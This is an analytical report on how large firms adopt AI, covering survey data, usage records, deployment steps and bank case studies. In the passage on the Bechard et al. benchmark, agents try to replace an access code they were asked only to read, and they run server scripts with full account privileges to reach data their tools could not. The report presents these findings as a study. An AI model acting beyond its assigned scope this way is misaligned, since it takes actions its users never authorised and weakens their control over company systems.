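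About ten points of that 13-point rise came from organisations moving beyond trials. In the $1 billion group, the share that reported experimenting with or piloting agents fell from 43% in 2025 to 33% in 2026, while the share that reported not using them at all fell only from 30% to 27%. A year from trial to scaling would fit the common estimate of how long large companies take, but the survey doesn't follow individual organisations or give the date when any of them began.

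A company that is scaling agents may be doing so in only a small part of its business. Across organisations of all sizes, no more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. The shares were highest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, and technology companies were well ahead of other industries in software engineering. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 31% were scaling coding agents.

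In McKinsey's survey, 40% of large organisations were scaling agents, almost the same as the 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees that the Census Bureau found using any AI at all. The two figures can't describe the same population. McKinsey's size threshold is much higher, which explains part of the difference, but its respondents also chose to take part in a consultancy's survey about AI, and people whose companies are doing nothing with AI have less reason to. Of the roughly 1,500 respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 654 were also chief executives or held other top positions, and they may know more about what their company has announced than about how an individual department works.

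McKinsey has a commercial interest in the results. Tinkoff and Van der Veken are global leaders of QuantumBlack, the firm's AI consulting arm, and they advise companies to redesign their work around AI, which is a service McKinsey sells. This gives them a reason to emphasise that large companies are pulling ahead. It probably matters less for the rise from 27% to 40%, since they had the same interest in 2025. They also checked year-to-year changes by comparing the full sample with the 552 people who answered both surveys, and found the same pattern, though they mention this check in connection with job cuts and not agents.

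### Outside the United States

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. According to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the NBER's summary of the study, the rate was highest in the United States, at 78%, and lowest in Australia, at 59%. Larger firms were significantly more likely to use AI in this survey too. Only 41% of firms used language models to generate text, so a good part of the overall rate again comes from other kinds of AI.

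Changes to surveys make it harder to compare AI use over time in Europe, as in the United States. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, which surveys enterprises on their use of information technology. In 2025 Eurostat added a category for AI that generates images, video and audio, so some firms may count as users that year only because of the new category.

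About 75% of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected their firms to be using AI over the next three years, only six points above the current rate. If they are right, most further change will have to come from heavier use at firms that already have it. The executives themselves have plenty of room to use it more. More than two-thirds used AI regularly in their own work, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

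## How deeply large firms use AI, according to usage records

Surveys record whether a firm uses AI, but seldom how much. The companies that supply AI products log every message a customer sends and every answer the model returns. These usage records don't depend on anyone's memory or on what a respondent takes "AI" to mean, and they show, week by week, whether a firm that bought a tool went on to use it. But each set of records covers only one supplier's customers and doesn't measure how useful the answers were. The supplier also decides which results to publish.

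The most detailed study so far is by Chatterji and colleagues, who had access to OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise use. OpenAI employs three of the five authors and paid the other two, David Holtz of Columbia Business School and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School, as contractors. OpenAI benefits from evidence that its customers' use is growing, so there is reason to be careful with the growth figures. But the paper also reports that large companies use the product less per employee than smaller ones, a finding that does little to help OpenAI sell it.

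The study uses four samples. The broadest, used to measure growth, covers organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. The second contains 17.4 million messages, sent six months after adoption, from 1,764 organisations with identifiable industries and job titles. For the third, software sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 of those organisations by type of task. No researcher read individual customers' messages. The fourth links 417 American public companies to their financial accounts.

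That last sample contains 521 yearly observations of 417 companies. In 12 of them, the company had a workspace but sent no messages all year. Some of these companies may only just have signed up.

### Growth among old and new customers

The study measures use mainly in output tokens, the short words or parts of longer words that a model produces. Output tokens from all ChatGPT Enterprise customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted the product by June 2025, they rose nearly fourfold.

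If total output in June 2025 is 1, all from existing customers, then by March 2026 those customers produced about 4 and newer customers about 3. Existing customers therefore accounted for 3 of the 6 units of growth, or half. Their output doubled about every four and a half months, while the Census Bureau's rate of AI use among large firms rose by only a few points at a time. A survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI would miss all of the existing customers' growth, since they would have answered yes in both months.

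In early 2026, growth in use sped up at the same time for every group of customers, whether they had adopted in 2024 or late 2025. If use depended only on time since adoption, growth should have sped up earlier for the older customers. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the rise appears to reflect developments that affected customers broadly, not only the normal growth in use after adoption. They do not say which developments, and a new model, a new product function or a general change in attitudes would all fit the pattern.

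Token counts can also rise without people giving the model more work. If a new version answers the same questions at twice the length, output tokens double. The study also counts messages and active users, but its main growth figures are in tokens, so it is hard to tell how much of the sevenfold rise comes from extra work and how much from longer answers.

### Larger companies adopt more often but use less per employee

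Public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were much larger than those without it. In 2024 the median adopter had 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt it in a given year, after adjusting for differences between industries. When companies were ranked only against others in their own industry, the gap was 11.3 points.

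These gaps probably understate the effect of size. To protect commercially sensitive information, the study included only a random sample of adopters but nearly all non-adopters. This makes adoption look rarer than it was and shrinks every percentage-point difference. Some companies counted as non-adopters may also use a competitor's product instead of ChatGPT Enterprise.

Among companies that had adopted, the pattern reversed. The authors related the logarithm of weekly output tokens per employee to the logarithm of the number of employees, holding industry and financial measures such as revenue per employee constant. The coefficient was −0.667, so for a company with ten times as many employees the estimate is

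10^(−0.667) ≈ 0.22

or about a fifth as many tokens per employee. Ten times the staff at a fifth of the use each makes only about twice as many tokens in total.

By the same kind of calculation, the share of employees who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given week was seven or eight percentage points lower in a company ten times as large, but the number of messages per active user was almost the same at every size.

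Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the cause may be mechanical or organisational. A mechanical cause could be that companies first buy the product for a single division. A thousand users are a third of the staff at a company with 3,000 employees but 1% at a company with 100,000. Large companies may also be more likely to use several AI suppliers, in which case OpenAI's records would capture a smaller share of their AI use. The results on company size cover the financial years 2024 and 2025, so they mostly predate the rise of early 2026.

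Employment-weighted survey rates are a poor guide to individual use. OpenAI's records suggest that the share of employees who use a tool is lowest in the largest companies, which count most towards those rates.

### Who sends the messages

Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, while managers, directors and executives sent fewer. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the announcement accompanying the study, puts the difference between early-career employees and executives at 13 messages a week. It contrasts this with the finding of many surveys that leaders use AI more than their staff.

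The two findings can both be true. A survey that asks executives whether they use AI measures how many of them do. The usage records count messages from active users, and the study had no figures for each firm's headcount at each level. Executives could be more likely than trainees to use ChatGPT in a given week but send fewer messages when they do. In the average firm, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users and early-career workers 7%, but many users had no identifiable job title.

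Employees throughout the company used ChatGPT Enterprise. Engineers and technical staff were only about 11% of weekly users at the average firm, and finance and marketing staff were about 5% each. More than half of all users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week, which agrees with the Census Bureau's finding that workers mostly use generative AI to write and edit text. Each profession also had its own uses, such as tax questions in finance departments, alongside the writing and technical tasks that were common across professions.

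### The heaviest users and typical firms

OpenAI published a second set of figures in August 2026. Its *Enterprise signals* ranks enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". In January 2026 frontier firms produced 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, and by June 8.3 times as many. The June ratio was highest in information and technology (11.7) and lowest in manufacturing (5.3).

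All these customers could buy the same models, so new releases alone cannot explain why some used them so much more than others. Typical firms' token use also grew over the past year, by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 depending on the industry. OpenAI takes this as a sign that many of them still mostly use simple chat assistants.

The "frontier" ranking divides tokens by active users, so employees who never log in do not count. It therefore does not measure how widely a company has spread AI, although the word "frontier" suggests that it does. A company where 20 programmers run agents all day and 5,000 colleagues do not use AI could rank near the top.

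A few heavy users can also create most of the gap. Suppose two firms each have 100 active users. At the first, each user produces 10,000 tokens a week with a chatbot. At the second, 95 people do the same, and five programmers each use agents to produce a million tokens a week. The second firm averages 59,500 tokens per user, nearly six times as many as the first, although 95% of its users work in the same way as those at the first.

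Agents probably account for much of the widening. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, which end in March, ChatGPT and similar tools produced the overwhelming majority of tokens. By June, Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other multi-step tasks, produced 64% of the tokens that Codex and ChatGPT together generated for enterprise customers. OpenAI notes that this share reflects the length of agents' output as well as how often people use them.

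OpenAI ranks firms afresh every month, so the frontier firms in June may not be the same ones as in January. The rising ratio shows that use became more unequal, but not that one group of companies steadily pulled away from the others. To show that, OpenAI would have to follow the January group through to June.

The figures on advanced functions are easier to interpret because they are counts of people. A skill is a set of reusable instructions, and a plugin can combine skills with connections to a company's data and software. In OpenAI's example, a sales plugin contains instructions for the team's usual methods and has access to its customer database, so an agent can draft a reply to a client from current records.

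| Share of weekly active users | Frontier firms | Typical firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use plugins | 21% | 9% |
| Use skills | 19% | 3% |

Plugins and skills are the closest thing to integration in these records, since they give the model access to the data and procedures of a particular job. Even at frontier firms, about four in five active users used no plugins in a given week. OpenAI compares this with its own staff, 95% of whom use plugins weekly, and concludes that there is room for much more use. But its staff make the product and work largely in software, so few companies could expect to reach that level soon. The comparison between the two groups of customers is also biased, because agents with more tools tend to carry out longer tasks and produce more tokens, so using plugins helps to put a firm in the top 10%.

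### Agents outside engineering

The number of Codex users is also growing outside software departments. Between February and June 2026, the number of people using Codex each week at enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering.

OpenAI reports the growth multiples but not the numbers of users. Codex began with programmers, so the other departments must have started from a very low base. If, hypothetically, 100 lawyers and 50,000 engineers had used it in February, a 108-fold rise would have added 10,700 lawyers, while a fivefold rise would have added 200,000 engineers. With almost any realistic starting numbers, engineering would still have added more users. The multiples are good evidence that lawyers and recruiters have begun to try agents, but very weak evidence of how many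 rely on them.

People outside engineering often use agents for technical work too. In a sample of more than 10 million messages to ChatGPT and Codex, coding and "system or agent operations" together made up nearly 75% of the messages to agents. Coding accounted for almost 60% of agent messages from design departments, and system and agent operations accounted for 32% of those from recruiters. A recruiter who has an agent build a tool for tracking candidates is doing something new, but has not handed over the work of judging candidates.

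ChatGPT Enterprise records leave out the work that companies delegate through the API. Anthropic analysed its API traffic in September 2025 and found that 77% of companies' use was automation, and that companies often delegated the full task, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025). The Census Bureau found that two-thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to help workers with existing tasks. These findings are compatible because the Bureau counts firms, while Anthropic measures traffic. One insurer that sends every claim through a model may generate more traffic than thousands of firms whose staff ask for help with a letter.

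### What Claude could do and what people use it for

*Labor market impacts of AI*, a March 2026 paper from Anthropic, directly compares AI use with AI capability in each occupation. It takes its list of tasks from O*NET, an American database covering around 800 occupations, and its capability ratings from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if this would need additional software, and 0 otherwise.

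To measure use, Anthropic checked which of the feasible tasks appeared often enough in work-related conversations with Claude or in API traffic. It gave a task full weight if people had fully automated it and half weight if they worked on it together with the model. It then averaged these weights across each job's tasks, according to the share of working time each task takes. If a worker spends 60% of the day on a task that people have automated with Claude, 20% on one they do together with Claude and 20% on one that never appears in the records, the job scores 0.6 + 0.1 + 0, or 70%.

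In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated as theoretically possible for a language model, and Claude covered 33%. Programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. Data entry keyers, who read documents and type in their contents, had 67%. About 30% of American workers were in jobs with no coverage at all, such as cooks and lifeguards.

The method makes the gap between 94% and 33% look wider than it is. Because of the half weight, tasks that people bring to Claude could make up anywhere from 33% to 66% of computer and mathematical work. The records also cover only Claude, so a task that people do only with ChatGPT counts as unused.

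Other features make the gap look narrower. A task counts as covered once enough people have used Claude for it, even if most workers in the occupation still do it by hand, so 75% coverage does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of programmers' work. The ratings also date from early 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. The 94% is an estimate of the tasks a language model could speed up, made without testing models on them, and speeding up a task is a looser standard than doing it reliably. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, adjusted coverage for how often Claude succeeds and found that it succeeds less often on longer tasks.

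One task in the remaining gap is authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. Eloundou and colleagues gave it the top rating, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Anthropic's paper lists legal constraints, the need for particular software and human checking among the reasons a feasible task may not show up in use.

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index added a survey asking Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage (Anthropic, 2026). Average answers by occupation were generally higher than the coverage in Anthropic's records and lower than the theoretical ratings. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

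The workers' answers were bound to fall somewhat below the ratings, because doing a task entirely alone is harder than doubling a person's speed at it. The answers also exceed observed use, which is more informative because it suggests that even regular users think AI could do more of their work than they or their colleagues give it. But Anthropic points out that the survey reaches people who use AI more than most, and that not everybody does every task listed for their occupation. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. The survey and the coverage measure also describe individual users and occupations, not large firms, so they can only suggest where a large firm's unused capability might be.

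### Use without a measure of value

OpenAI concedes that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one. In its August announcement, it gives customers' stories instead. At Virgin Atlantic, for example, engineers reportedly used Codex to rework old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks. Such stories may well be accurate, but they are weak evidence about the average customer.

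In the study of public companies, those in the upper half for tokens per employee tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee than companies without ChatGPT Enterprise. Some of the difference remained after Chatterji and colleagues adjusted for industry and size, especially for market value. Lighter users looked much like non-adopters on these measures. More productive companies may simply buy more AI, and the researchers do not claim that AI use caused the better results. They found no statistically significant link between revenue per employee in one year and AI use in the next, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

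Linking use to output requires records from inside a firm. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) used such records from their own employer to follow the same employees over time, and found that output rose as people took up new AI tools. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Anthropic makes the tools and has rebuilt its work around them, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to what a bank or a manufacturer would see.

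A firm whose output tokens rise sevenfold may get seven times as much text, but its staff have no more time to check it, so more tokens do not necessarily mean more finished work. According to the same study, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six times as many hours as its employees by August 2026. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

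For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Usage logs would not record this reorganisation. If a company has an agent write the first draft of every contract and moves two lawyers to negotiation, the supplier sees only a rise in tokens from the legal department.

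## The steps between a model's release and its use in a company's work

Usage records begin on the day a customer's employees can log in. By then a large firm may have spent months choosing a use for the model, reviewing its security and negotiating a contract, and may not yet have connected any company data. Several large banks have published dates for one capability, answering employees' questions from the company's own documents. GPT-4 could do this well when OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, if someone first found the right document for it.

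To turn that capability into regular work, a large firm usually goes through eight steps, though not always in this order.

| Step | Who usually decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of use | Head of the business unit that will pay | No clear return, or nobody to take responsibility for the result |
| Security and legal review | Security, legal and compliance departments | Doubts about where company data goes |
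| Purchase | Budget holder and procurement department | Price, the supplier's country, the supplier's own conditions |
| Connection to data | Owners of each data source and the IT department | Conflicting records, unclear ownership, access rights |
| Pilot | Business unit | Little use, or no plan for what comes next |
| Testing | Experts from the business and risk staff | Results below the agreed pass mark |
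| Rollout | Senior management | Cost, or failures that appear only at scale |
| Training | Managers of the units concerned | Staff who can't or won't use the tool |

### Choosing, reviewing and buying

Morgan Stanley began with narrow aims for its financial advisers, such as finding information faster and summarising research reports, according to OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*. Progress on aims like these is easier to measure than progress on a general wish to use AI. A healthcare executive interviewed for Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) had often seen organisations start pilots without knowing how they would expand a successful one.

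The business unit also has to justify the price. In American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*, Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, described per-employee licence fees as an obstacle because managers ask in advance what return each person will bring. JPMorganChase instead built LLM Suite, a portal through which staff use models from outside suppliers. The bank pays only for the computing they use, so an employee who never logs in costs almost nothing. Building the portal took about a year.

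Security and legal staff mainly want to know where the company's data will go. JPMorganChase does not let suppliers train their models on its data, and Waldron noted that employees now type a great deal of information into their requests. At Morgan Stanley, one of the first questions was whether OpenAI would train the public ChatGPT on the bank's information, and OpenAI's agreement to retain none of it helped settle the matter. The Spanish bank BBVA involved its security, legal and compliance teams from the start. According to OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025), the bank also wanted to give employees an approved tool so that they would not experiment with unapproved ones. A slow review can therefore increase the risk it is meant to reduce if staff paste company documents into personal accounts while they wait.

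When buying AI, 77% of the companies in Deloitte's survey consider the country where the supplier developed it. Suppliers may also set conditions. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks and investment firms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). A bank needs a ChatGPT Enterprise account and OpenAI's clearance before it can buy the product.

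The product may save the buyer some work later. It comes with about 50 connectors to outside software and data, and a bank can link its existing subscriptions to services such as Bloomberg. Administrators can choose which functions each role may use. Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore helped OpenAI choose the features, so other banks can benefit from their experience. Each bank still has to connect and check its own internal records.

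### Why a model that does well on tests lacks what the firm knows

Public tests normally put everything the model needs into the question or rely on knowledge it could have learned in training, but questions at work often depend on records that only the firm has. If an adviser asks whether a client may buy a particular fund, for example, the answer depends on the client's risk category and this month's list of approved funds, neither of which is in the question.

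Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, put this formally. If X is the question, Z the firm's relevant information and Y the correct answer, the task is

Y = h(X, Z)

where h is the rule that leads to the answer. If Z contains information about Y that X does not, any system that sees only X must sometimes be wrong. Its lowest possible error rate is

E[1 − maxᵧ p(y | X)]

which is the average chance that even the likeliest answer to a question is wrong.

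If 70% of clients in the adviser's situation are allowed to buy the fund, a model without the records does best by always answering yes, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. A much larger model would have the same error rate. A system that reads the client's and fund's names from the question and looks both up can do better. Singh and colleagues prove that its error rate is no higher than the rate at which it misreads questions. If it misreads 4% of questions, it answers at most 4% incorrectly.

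The proof assumes that the records are correct and that the software applies the right rule. Singh and colleagues recommend using small language models to read requests, with databases and ordinary software doing the rest. The part of their proof about missing information does not fully support this recommendation, because it compares the combined system with a model that cannot look anything up. An agent built on a large model could also consult the same records and avoid the 30% error rate.

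In a large company, making sure the records are correct can take a lot of work. Before JPMorganChase connects a data source to LLM Suite, its staff check whether the source is authoritative, who is responsible for it, and whether it duplicates or contradicts another. If two departments keep different lists of approved funds, the model can accurately quote the wrong one. The IT department usually can't decide alone which list is authoritative.

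Company rules can be just as hard for a model to find out. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) had agents work in ERPNext, an ERP system, and save notes on what they learned. One agent noted that switching on a setting called "so_required" allowed invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests. An experienced clerk might know this, but a new model would probably go by the name.

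Access rights cause a different problem, because the information exists but not everyone is allowed to see it. Suppose a firm keeps its staff handbook and its salary file in the same document store. If the assistant searches with an administrator's account, it might show a colleague's salary to an employee who asks about pay bands. If it searches with the employee's own permissions, two people can get different answers to the same question, and the firm has to test the assistant for each role.

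Morgan Stanley limited the problem by having GPT-4 answer only from the bank's own content, with links to the source documents. Its staff worked with OpenAI on how the system found the right passage. They say it went from answering 7,000 questions to answering any question from a collection of 100,000 documents, but not how long this took. At BBVA, a nine-person legal team handles about 40,000 questions a year from branch managers, or roughly 18 per lawyer each working day. An assistant now drafts the replies from several internal sources, which it could not do if the bank had never written down its legal positions.

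### Agents inside company software

Looking up a document is simpler than changing a record in a company system. Bechard and colleagues, most of whom work for the business-software company ServiceNow, measured how well agents could do both. They set 729 tasks on three platforms: ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests, GitLab, which they use for software development, and ERPNext. They gave four models three kinds of access. A web agent clicked through the pages as a person would. A tool-use agent chose from a fixed list of operations, such as creating an incident report. A terminal agent wrote its own commands and sent them to the platform's API.

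Depending on the model, the terminal agents completed 73–79% of the tasks, the web agents 69–80%, and the tool-use agents 33–39%. Terminal agents were much cheaper than web agents. With Claude Opus 4.6, a task cost an average of $1.22 through the terminal and $3.97 through the browser.

Success rates differ greatly between kinds of task, which the averages don't show. The table gives average success rates across the four models for some of the tasks on ServiceNow's platform.

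| Task | Terminal agent | Web agent | Tool-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order an item from the company catalogue | 96.1% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Create a record, such as an incident report | 89.0% | 67.0% | 2.0% |
| Read or compare values on a dashboard chart | 39.1% | 36.2% | 11.9% |
| Switch to another user's account as an administrator | 0% | 95.0% | 0% |

Bechard and colleagues also tested whether an agent could complete ten versions of the same task, each with different names and values. The terminal agent got all ten right in 69.4% of the combinations of model and item (25 of 36) for catalogue orders, and in 55% for creating records. It never got all ten right on tasks that required reading or computing a displayed value.

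The two kinds of task differ in where the information comes from. A request to order a laptop contains nearly everything the agent needs, and the platform has a definite place to put each item. A figure on a chart may not be stored anywhere, so the terminal agent has to find the underlying records and recalculate it. Its result can differ because of how the chart rounds or groups the data. But the web agent could see the chart and did no better, so access to the displayed value was not enough. A finance department that wanted an agent to report figures from its dashboards would probably have to give it the definitions behind those figures, then check whether that solved the problem.

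The tool-use agents did badly mainly because their connection limited what they could do. Their list for ServiceNow's platform had 83 operations but did not cover 210 of the 330 tasks. When the researchers replaced the list with a single general tool that could send any request to the API, Opus 4.6's success rate on that platform rose from 16.1% to 79.5%. A firm can therefore have a connector in place, count the data step as finished, and still have an agent that can't do the work.

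Giving an agent more freedom makes the security review harder. In one GitLab task, agents only had to read an access code for a news feed, but three of the four models tried to replace the code with a new one. Limiting an agent to a short list of tools did not fully prevent such behaviour. On 12 tasks where no tool could reach the data, the tool-use agent created a script that ran on the platform's server with all the privileges of its account. Bechard and colleagues conclude that firms should restrict the permissions of an agent's account, for instance by making it read-only, rather than rely on limiting its commands.

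The experiment doesn't show that such agents are ready to work unsupervised, and the researchers say so. The tasks were simple, each involved a single platform, and nobody tried to trick the agents. The scoring programs checked whether the requested record existed, but not whether the agent had changed anything else. A separate audit found unrequested changes in only 9 of 465 terminal-agent tasks that asked purely for information. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better on charts. ServiceNow gains if companies automate work on its platform, though its researchers published a weak result for agents using an off-the-shelf set of tools for that platform.

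### Pilot, testing, rollout and training

A pilot can avoid most of the difficulties of regular use. Deloitte describes the typical pilot as a small team working for a few months with cleaned-up data in an isolated environment. Regular use requires connections to existing systems, security and compliance checks, monitoring and maintenance. Deloitte says a project that a firm expects to take three months can take 18 if integration proves complicated. It gives no data for these figures and sells help with integration, so the 18 months is best read as a consultant's warning, not an average.

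Morgan Stanley tried its assistant with 1,000 financial advisers in 2023 before offering it to all of them. The trade publication ThinkAdvisor (2023) put the firm's adviser count at about 16,000 in 2021, so the pilot covered roughly 6%. A pilot of that size can show which questions people actually ask, but it is less likely to reveal rare errors or whether other staff will want the tool.

Testing works best when the firm sets the pass mark beforehand. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports on tests at a global bank where models drafted credit memos, which set out the case for a loan. To pass, a model needed at least 70% of its citations to be sound and no more than 5% of its output to be invented. People graded the drafts, and the best model reached 88% and 1.6%. In another workflow, which converted the bank's procedures into a new form, analysts spent 2.9 hours correcting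 each document, compared with 27.4 hours before, but the saving is uncertain because the earlier figure is an estimate. The pass mark for citations was low enough that a memo could meet it with six bad citations out of 20, so the bank presumably meant somebody to check every memo.

At Morgan Stanley, advisers and specialists graded the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence. The bank also ran a fixed set of sample questions every day to catch answers that had got worse. Such testing continues for as long as the tool is in use, and the firm needs to repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

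Rollout can be quick once the earlier steps are complete. JPMorganChase's LLM Suite went from no users to 200,000 within eight months, according to the company's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025). But many employees with access to AI tools don't use them daily. In Deloitte's survey, companies gave just under 60% of workers access to approved AI tools, and fewer than 60% of those workers used them in their daily work, so at most about 36% of the workforce were daily users. At JPMorganChase, about half of the 250,000 staff with access used LLM Suite daily, according to CeFPro Connect, a publication for risk professionals.

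Firms can put off training more easily than any other step, although the leaders in Deloitte's survey named a lack of skills as the biggest barrier to bringing AI into existing work. BBVA trained 250 senior leaders, including its chairman and chief executive, and recruited experienced users to run workshops for their colleagues.

Published figures disagree on how often BBVA's staff use ChatGPT. BBVA announced in 2025 that 83% of licensed staff used it at least once a day, but OpenAI's account from that November gives 83% as the weekly figure. In June, OpenAI (2026) reported that more than 70% used it, giving this as weekly use in one passage and monthly use in another. The difference matters because an employee who opens ChatGPT once a month has hardly changed how they work.

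### What banks must validate

Regulation can add a formal test before a model goes into use. In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance on how banks should manage the risk of relying on models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into numerical estimates.

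Under the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. Independent experts examine the design, compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. If the need is urgent, the bank may start before validation is complete, but should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the supplier withholds the code and data. The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

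A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank has to determine the controls for them through its own risk management. The same loan file could therefore contain a repayment estimate that the guidance covers and a memo, drafted by a language model, that it doesn't cover.

The usual method would be hard to apply to the memo in any case. A bank can compare its repayment estimates with the number of borrowers who later default, but no later event shows whether a summary was good. The supervisors planned to ask banks for information about their generative and agentic AI, according to a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks (OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)). An opinion article in American Banker complained that the guidance left bankers to sort out many of their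 concerns about AI for themselves.

The exclusion's effect on speed is uncertain. A bank might take it as permission to approve language models faster, or its risk department might keep using the old procedure because supervisors haven't offered another. The agencies set no standard duration for validation and say its timing depends on the model's purpose and how often the model changes. Repeated validation would be expensive for a bank whose supplier releases a new version every two months.

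### Dates from three banks

Morgan Stanley's rollout of GPT-4 has the clearest dates. On the day the model was released, Morgan Stanley (2023) announced that it was among the first organisations to use it and was developing a service for its advisers. The assistant, which was connected to the bank's documents, went live on 18 September, a date Fortune (2023) confirmed with the bank. That was 188 days, or just over six months, after the public release. The project took longer than that, because the bank had access to GPT-4 before the public did.

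The same bank's investment banking and trading division waited longer. CNBC's *AI on the trading floor* reports that the division began to get a similar assistant, AskResearchGPT, in the summer of 2024. If the assistant ran on the original GPT-4, that was 14 to 18 months after the model's release. This second division started about a year after the first, even though the bank already had a working assistant, an agreement with OpenAI and a way of testing answers. Some of that delay may have been a choice to learn from the advisers' experience.

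A JPMorganChase team began work on the bank's LLM Suite portal around mid-2023. Fortune (2024) reported that many employees in the asset and wealth management division had access by 26 July 2024. CNBC reported that the portal started with an OpenAI model, but didn't name the version. If it was the original GPT-4, the lag between the model's release and employees' access was at most 500 days. If it was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, the lag was at most 74 days, although the bank had been working on the portal for about a year. A firm that switches to the newest model shortly before launch can therefore report a short lag after a long project.

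The 500 days cover only the wait for access. In June 2025, almost 27 months after GPT-4's release, the bank still described its next tasks as connecting more internal data sources and building agents that carry out several steps. LLM Suite was connected to some company data by then, but the bank had not finished making the tool part of particular jobs. CeFPro Connect reports that the bank now updates the platform every eight weeks as it connects more data and applications, about as often as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model.

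BBVA bought a finished product rather than building a portal. In May 2024 it gave employees 3,300 ChatGPT Enterprise licences, about 14 months after GPT-4's release and nine months after OpenAI launched the Enterprise product. A year later it had 11,000. On 12 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to cover all 120,000 employees, and by 11 June 2026 about 100,000 were using ChatGPT Enterprise. Adding the last 89,000 or so users took at most about a year, roughly half of it after the agreement.

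| Bank and tool | Time since GPT-4's release | What the bank had by then |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, advisers' assistant | 188 days | A tool connected to the bank's documents |
| BBVA, ChatGPT Enterprise | About 14 months | 3,300 licences |
| Morgan Stanley, AskResearchGPT | 14–18 months | Start of rollout in a second division |
| JPMorganChase, LLM Suite | At most 500 days | Access for many staff in one division |

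These banks are probably faster than the typical large firm. They chose to publicise their projects, and OpenAI uses two of them as customer stories. A company that gave up after its pilot would have no launch date to publish. JPMorganChase also had an AI research lab and a data strategy years before ChatGPT.

### Which steps can overlap

Morgan Stanley could be quick partly because it was already developing its service when GPT-4 came out. BBVA also did some of the steps at the same time, with its lawyers and security staff working alongside the people planning the rollout.

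The example of a hypothetical insurer shows how much time this can save. The insurer wants a model released on 1 June 2026 to draft replies to customers' letters using its claims records. The durations in the table are invented.

| Step | Length | One step at a time | With overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of use | 4 weeks | 1 June – 29 June | 1 June – 29 June |
| Security and legal review | 8 weeks | 29 June – 24 August | 29 June – 24 August |
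| Purchase | 4 weeks | 24 August – 21 September | 27 July – 24 August |
| Connection to data | 12 weeks | 21 September – 14 December | 29 June – 21 September |
| Pilot | 8 weeks | 14 December – 8 February | 21 September – 16 November |
| Testing | 4 weeks | 8 February – 8 March | 19 October – 16 November |
| Rollout and training | 4 weeks | 8 March – 5 April | 16 November – 14 December |

The insurer finishes on 5 April 2027, after 44 weeks, if it takes one step at a time, and on 14 December 2026, after 28 weeks, if it overlaps some of them. Its staff can sort out conflicting claims records and agree who may see them before anyone signs a contract. They can negotiate the price during the legal review, and write test questions and training material during the pilot.

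Some steps still have to wait for others. The insurer should not send customers' letters to the supplier until the legal review is over and the contract is signed. It can't learn much from the pilot about the quality of the replies until the model has access to the claims records. General rollout has to wait for the test results, so that the insurer can still cancel it if they are poor.

With overlaps, the review and the data work run side by side, so only the longer one affects the finishing date. In weeks, the total is

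4 + max(8, 12) + 8 + 4 = 28

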